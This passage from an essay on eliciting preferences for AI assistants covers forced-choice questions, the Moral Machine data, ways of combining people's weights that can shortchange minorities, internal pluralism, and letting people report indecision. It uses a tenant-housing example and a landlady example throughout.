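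This recovers the size of each group but doesn't show which tenants belong to it. Nearly a quarter of the refusals come from tenants who put safety first. If the assistant asks a second, similar question, and a third when the first two answers conflict, the number of tenants placed in the wrong group falls to about 40. That takes an average of 2.2 questions per tenant and assumes that slips are independent.

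A small minority is harder to find. If only 50 of the 1,000 tenants traded safety off against rent, 44 of them would refuse, but so would 114 safety-first tenants by mistake, so any single refusal would more likely come from the majority. An assistant that used Bayes' rule to assign each tenant to the most likely group would report that all 1,000 put safety first, even after asking everybody once. It would need two refusals from the same tenant to conclude, with 74% confidence, that this tenant belonged to the minority.

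The association can ask fewer people if it only has to make one decision for the whole estate. A random sample of 100 tenants would usually give the split to within about 12 percentage points after correcting for noise. An assistant that recommends a flat to each tenant can't reduce the number of people it asks in this way.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to map contested preferences is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that opened in 2016. Users decide which of two groups a car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

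Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to let the car stay on course. Almost 493,000 users also described themselves, and splitting them by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference.

Many people can disagree with even a widespread preference. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Since every choice spares one group and kills the other, about 75 choices in 100 went to the young and 25 to the old. An assistant that skipped this question would be in much the same position as the one on the estate. But these are shares of choices, not of people, so part of the 25% may come from users who usually spared the young but gave more weight to another factor in some scenarios.

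The strength of several preferences also varied by region. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their users' choices and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. In the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker. In the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France, the preferences for sparing the young, women and fit people were much stronger, while the preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker. A prior fitted in Brazil would therefore make an assistant overconfident that people in Japan prefer to spare the young. Visitors to the site chose to take part, so the data do not represent each country's population, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating them as conclusive.

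Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules for automated cars. One rule puts human life before animal life, which matches the preferences of the website's users. But another, as summarised by the law firm Hunton, prohibits classifying people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data.

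An assistant advising a German carmaker would not need to ask the public about age, because no answer could change what the car may do. Skipping the question because the answer is predictable would lead to the opposite design, since the predicted answer is to spare the child and the rule requires the car to ignore age. Awad and colleagues do not think that policymakers must follow public opinion, but they say that a government which refuses to favour children will have to justify the refusal and should expect a backlash when a car first sacrifices children.

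### Choices that people reject as rules

The clash may be smaller than it looks, because the website never let users say that age should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with 2,352 people in Britain and the United States. Half had to choose which group a car should save, and their answers closely matched those of the website's users. The other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. In the choice between men and women, 87.7% saved women when they had to pick one group, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option.

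In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues object that the wording favoured equality. Two of the answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They point out that the same policy could be described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had run a second study in which the third answer did mention killing, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained very high on some questions, though. For example, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

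The reply also includes data from a page where Moral Machine users could adjust nine sliders, one for each factor, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. Users again showed a preference for the young. On gender and fitness, the most common position was equality. On social status, users had favoured the rich in their earlier choices but leaned towards equality when setting the sliders. Each slider started at the website's own estimate of the user's preference, which may have kept some settings away from the middle.

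Both sides therefore agree that users would not want a car to act on at least one regularity in the choices, the preference for high-status people. Whether the same is true of age depends on the method. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas slider responses clearly favoured children. An assistant that learned only from forced choices could not have discovered this dispute.

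### What averaging does to a minority

A self-driving car can't follow a different rule for each member of the public, so somebody has to combine their answers. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed fitting a set of weights to each person and averaging the weights. It applied this method to 1.3 million users of the Moral Machine, who had answered about 14 questions each.

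Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that averaging can leave a minority with much less than its share. They imagine two groups whose members agree among themselves, and picture each group's weights as an arrow. If differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between the arrows divided by 180°. For a minority share *α* and an angle *θ*, the averaged arrow lies at an angle *φ* from the majority's, where

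$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\theta}$$

and the minority wins a share *φ*/*θ* of the disputes. The table applies this to a minority of 30%.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority loses most where it disagrees most, because opposing weights cancel. When the arrows point in opposite directions, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the majority's arrow, which is shorter but ranks every pair the same way.

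Misreporting makes this worse. The majority can exaggerate its weights until the average matches what it actually wants, whatever weights the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group could gain by changing its report. For a minority of 30%, a stable outcome exists at any angle below about 155°.

Other ways of combining answers have their own problems. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority always wins, even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using their weights gives each group a chance proportional to its size and also rewards honesty. But it leaves a major decision to luck, and people may not want a stranger to set the rules for their roads. Feffer and colleagues suggest that systems also need room for debate between the groups.

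Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, reply that a fixed set of weights can be fair. They replace the ordinary average with the angular mean, the arrow that minimises the average squared angle to everyone's arrows. With two groups, it lies 30% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, so the minority wins 30% of disputes at every angle below 180° in the table. They also prove that, for any number of groups, each group agrees with at least its proportional share of the pairwise rankings in the long run, under the same assumption about the options.

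This general guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because pairs on which the groups agree also count toward it. Two groups at 90° agree on half of all pairs, so a 30% minority would get its "share" even if the majority chose every weight. The guarantee is most useful when groups are strongly opposed.

Baharav and colleagues also tested five ways of combining people's weights on three real datasets, including the Moral Machine. People's weights were similar enough that all five gave every group its share. The angular mean clearly beat the ordinary average only when the researchers selected subsets of people who disagreed more. Averaging is therefore risky in principle, but it seems to have done little harm in these populations.

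No method of combining answers can help a minority whose answers the assistant has invented. If it gives the 300 tenants the majority's weights, all 1,000 arrows are identical and their angular mean is the majority's arrow. Proportional influence is also the wrong aim for some disputes. If 30% of people wanted cars to spare the rich first, few would accept a car that did so in 30% of the disputed cases.

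### Several priorities in one person

Disagreement can also occur within one person. Flanigan and Si's *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (July 2026) models a person who judges a decision rule by several priorities at once. Here, a priority is one consistent way of judging the whole rule, such as by how many people it saves or how well it protects the person's family. It doesn't have to outrank the others.

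Some priorities concern how a rule treats many cases together, so a question about a single case can't show them. Suppose a landlady has two flats to let and two applicants, her nephew Ben and Ana. She gives a weight of 0.9 to sharing the flats out and 0.1 to helping her family.

| Who gets the two flats | Sharing out | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Ben and Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
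| Ana and Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ana and Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant asks who should get the first flat. Her wish to share favours Ben if Ana gets the second flat, and Ana if Ben does. The question doesn't mention the second flat, so these considerations cancel, and she chooses Ben because she slightly prefers family. The same happens when the assistant asks about the second flat. It concludes that she wants Ben to have both, which is almost the worst outcome by her own standards.

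More questions of this kind would not help. Flanigan and Si prove that when the evidence from a priority cancels exactly, the person's answers are indistinguishable from those of someone without that priority, except in how noisy they are. An assistant that suspects the priority exists still can't work out how much weight the person gives it.

When the evidence cancels only partly, an assistant may misread it. Suppose the landlady has two flats and wants Ben to get 60% of them and Ana 40%, with a penalty equal to the sum of the squared gaps from these shares. Giving one flat to Ben rather than Ana lowers the penalty by 0.70 if the other flat goes to Ana, but raises it by 0.30 if the other goes to Ben. If she averages the two cases when asked about each flat, she answers "Ben" both times, although one flat each would suit her far better.

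This may explain the result on gender and cars. People may want the rule as a whole to treat men and women equally, but a forced choice between a man and a woman gives them no way to say so. A slight preference for saving women could then decide nearly every answer. In a small case, an assistant can avoid this by asking about whole outcomes, such as one flat each or both to Ben. But with 20 flats and two applicants, there are over a million possible outcomes.

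### Letting people say that they can't decide

Priorities can also conflict over a single case, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a person's mother or 1,000 strangers. Standard models subtract the evidence for one option from the evidence for the other, so they treat an agonising choice like a trivial one. Flanigan and Si keep the two amounts separate. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the evidence for each option, they calculate

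$$r = s_1 + s_2, \qquad \kappa = s_1 - s_2$$

A person is indifferent when the total *r* is small, and conflicted when *r* is large but the difference *κ* is a small fraction of it.

People do seem to feel this kind of conflict. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which each person talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of the 20 hesitated, corrected themselves, expressed discomfort or showed some other sign of indecision at least once. One said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

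Forcing an answer hides this and may also mislead the learner. Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among five candidates with five features. When they couldn't decide, some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learner assumed ordinary Bradley-Terry answers, and its estimated weights were off by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. Its later choices lost only 0.5 to 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but 17 to 39% in the worst cases.

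An undecided answer is useful because it puts both a lower and an upper limit on a weight. Suppose a tenant feels torn whenever two values differ by less than a fifth of their total. If they can't decide whether one fire-safety grade is worth £300 a month, its value to them must lie between £200 and £450. A yes would show only that it is above £450, and a no only that it is below £200.

In another set of simulations, the learner chose its questions by information gain and knew how people answered. The table shows the results for one moderate level of indecision. The error is the sum of the differences between the true and estimated weights, and its maximum is 2.

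| How the learner treats indecision | Error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it as an answer and learns from it | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Makes people choose | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discards the question | 0.34 | 1.8% |

When the learner used reports of indecision, its error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which a real person might agree to answer. With forced choices, the error had not fallen that low after 100 questions. It made little difference whether people could report conflict and indifference separately or could only say "I can't decide", so a single extra button might be enough. Forced choices worked better only at the highest level of indecision.

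The comparison favored forced choices in one way, because the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts. But it also favored the extra answer, because real people might press the button to avoid thinking. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that this could remove some of the benefit, and that the gains may be smaller if the learner doesn't choose its own questions.

### Asking for priorities in words

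Comparisons can't reveal some priorities, so Flanigan and Si propose asking people about their priorities directly. The assistant first asks the person to describe how the decision rule should and shouldn't behave. It then shows comparisons and asks for the reasons behind some of the answers. If a reason mentions a new priority, the assistant adds it to the list and reinterprets the earlier answers. The assistant then uses the comparisons mainly to estimate how much each priority counts.

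The landlady might say at the start that nobody should get both flats. The assistant could then treat her two answers of "Ben" as a tie-break between cases that her main priority doesn't settle. It would still need another way to ask how much sharing matters to her, because her comparisons don't show this.

Turning words into a formula is the weak point. "Share the flats out" could mean equal numbers, equal value, or at least one flat for everyone who applies. Flanigan and Si suggest that the assistant should stay uncertain about which is meant and ask again when the difference would affect a decision. They argue that even a rough list of a person's own priorities may be more faithful than a precise model of the wrong kind. Nobody has yet tested the full procedure on people, but people can read the resulting list and correct it.

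### Who may drop a question

A designer can defend skipping a question by arguing that the answer is predictable. That argument is strongest for dominated pairs, where errors are rare and usually do little harm. It doesn't cover questions that people have a right to answer. Even if 99% of patients would agree to an operation, a surgeon who didn't ask would wrong all of them, including those who would have said yes. The answer provides very little information, but asking gives the patient control over the decision.

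An expert body such as the German commission can drop a question on principle. This protects people whom a majority would sacrifice, but it gives a few appointed members power over an issue on which much of the public may disagree. If people vote on which questions to ask, the majority can leave out the ones on which it would have to hear from the minority.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that AI should be aligned with preferences at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, that some values can't be compared on a common scale, and that preferences change with time and context. Adding up many people's preferences may also not reflect what is good for them or what is morally acceptable. They propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiate standards suited to its social role, and that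 the system follow those standards instead.

On this view, the assistant's role determines which questions it needs to ask. A standard for letting agents could forbid choosing tenants by ethnicity, so an assistant would have no reason to ask landlords about ethnicity. The standard could also require the assistant to ask every tenant about safety, even if the answers were predictable.

People who disagree about safety may also disagree about the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend looking for terms that everyone can accept, instead of maximising a total. On the estate, these might be a minimum grade for all the buildings and a choice of higher grades. Finding such terms still requires knowing that the 300 exist and what they would accept, so negotiation changes the purpose of asking people about their preferences but doesn't remove the need to ask. The paper presents its proposals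 as a research agenda, not as settled answers.

Some assumptions are unavoidable, because answers alone can't identify what people want. Even the Moral Machine, a survey of 40 million decisions, has assumptions built into the factors it includes and the answers it allows. Priors should therefore be used openly, so that people can see them and object. The housing association's report could say that the assistant assumed 1,000 answers and asked for none, so that readers don't mistake them for 1,000 votes in favour.

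The slider page on the Moral Machine showed users an estimate of their own preferences and let them correct it. More than 99% of the users who saw the page moved at least one slider, 585,531 people in all. But only about a third of them moved the least-adjusted slider, and nobody can tell whether the rest agreed with the estimate or didn't bother to change it.

People who disagree with an openly stated assumption have to make the effort to object. If the association published its assumption and half of the 300 tenants who disagreed objected, it would count 850 tenants in favour and 150 against. A visible default that people can overrule works well when few of them would want to. When a small sample shows a split like 70/30, the assistant should ask each person directly.
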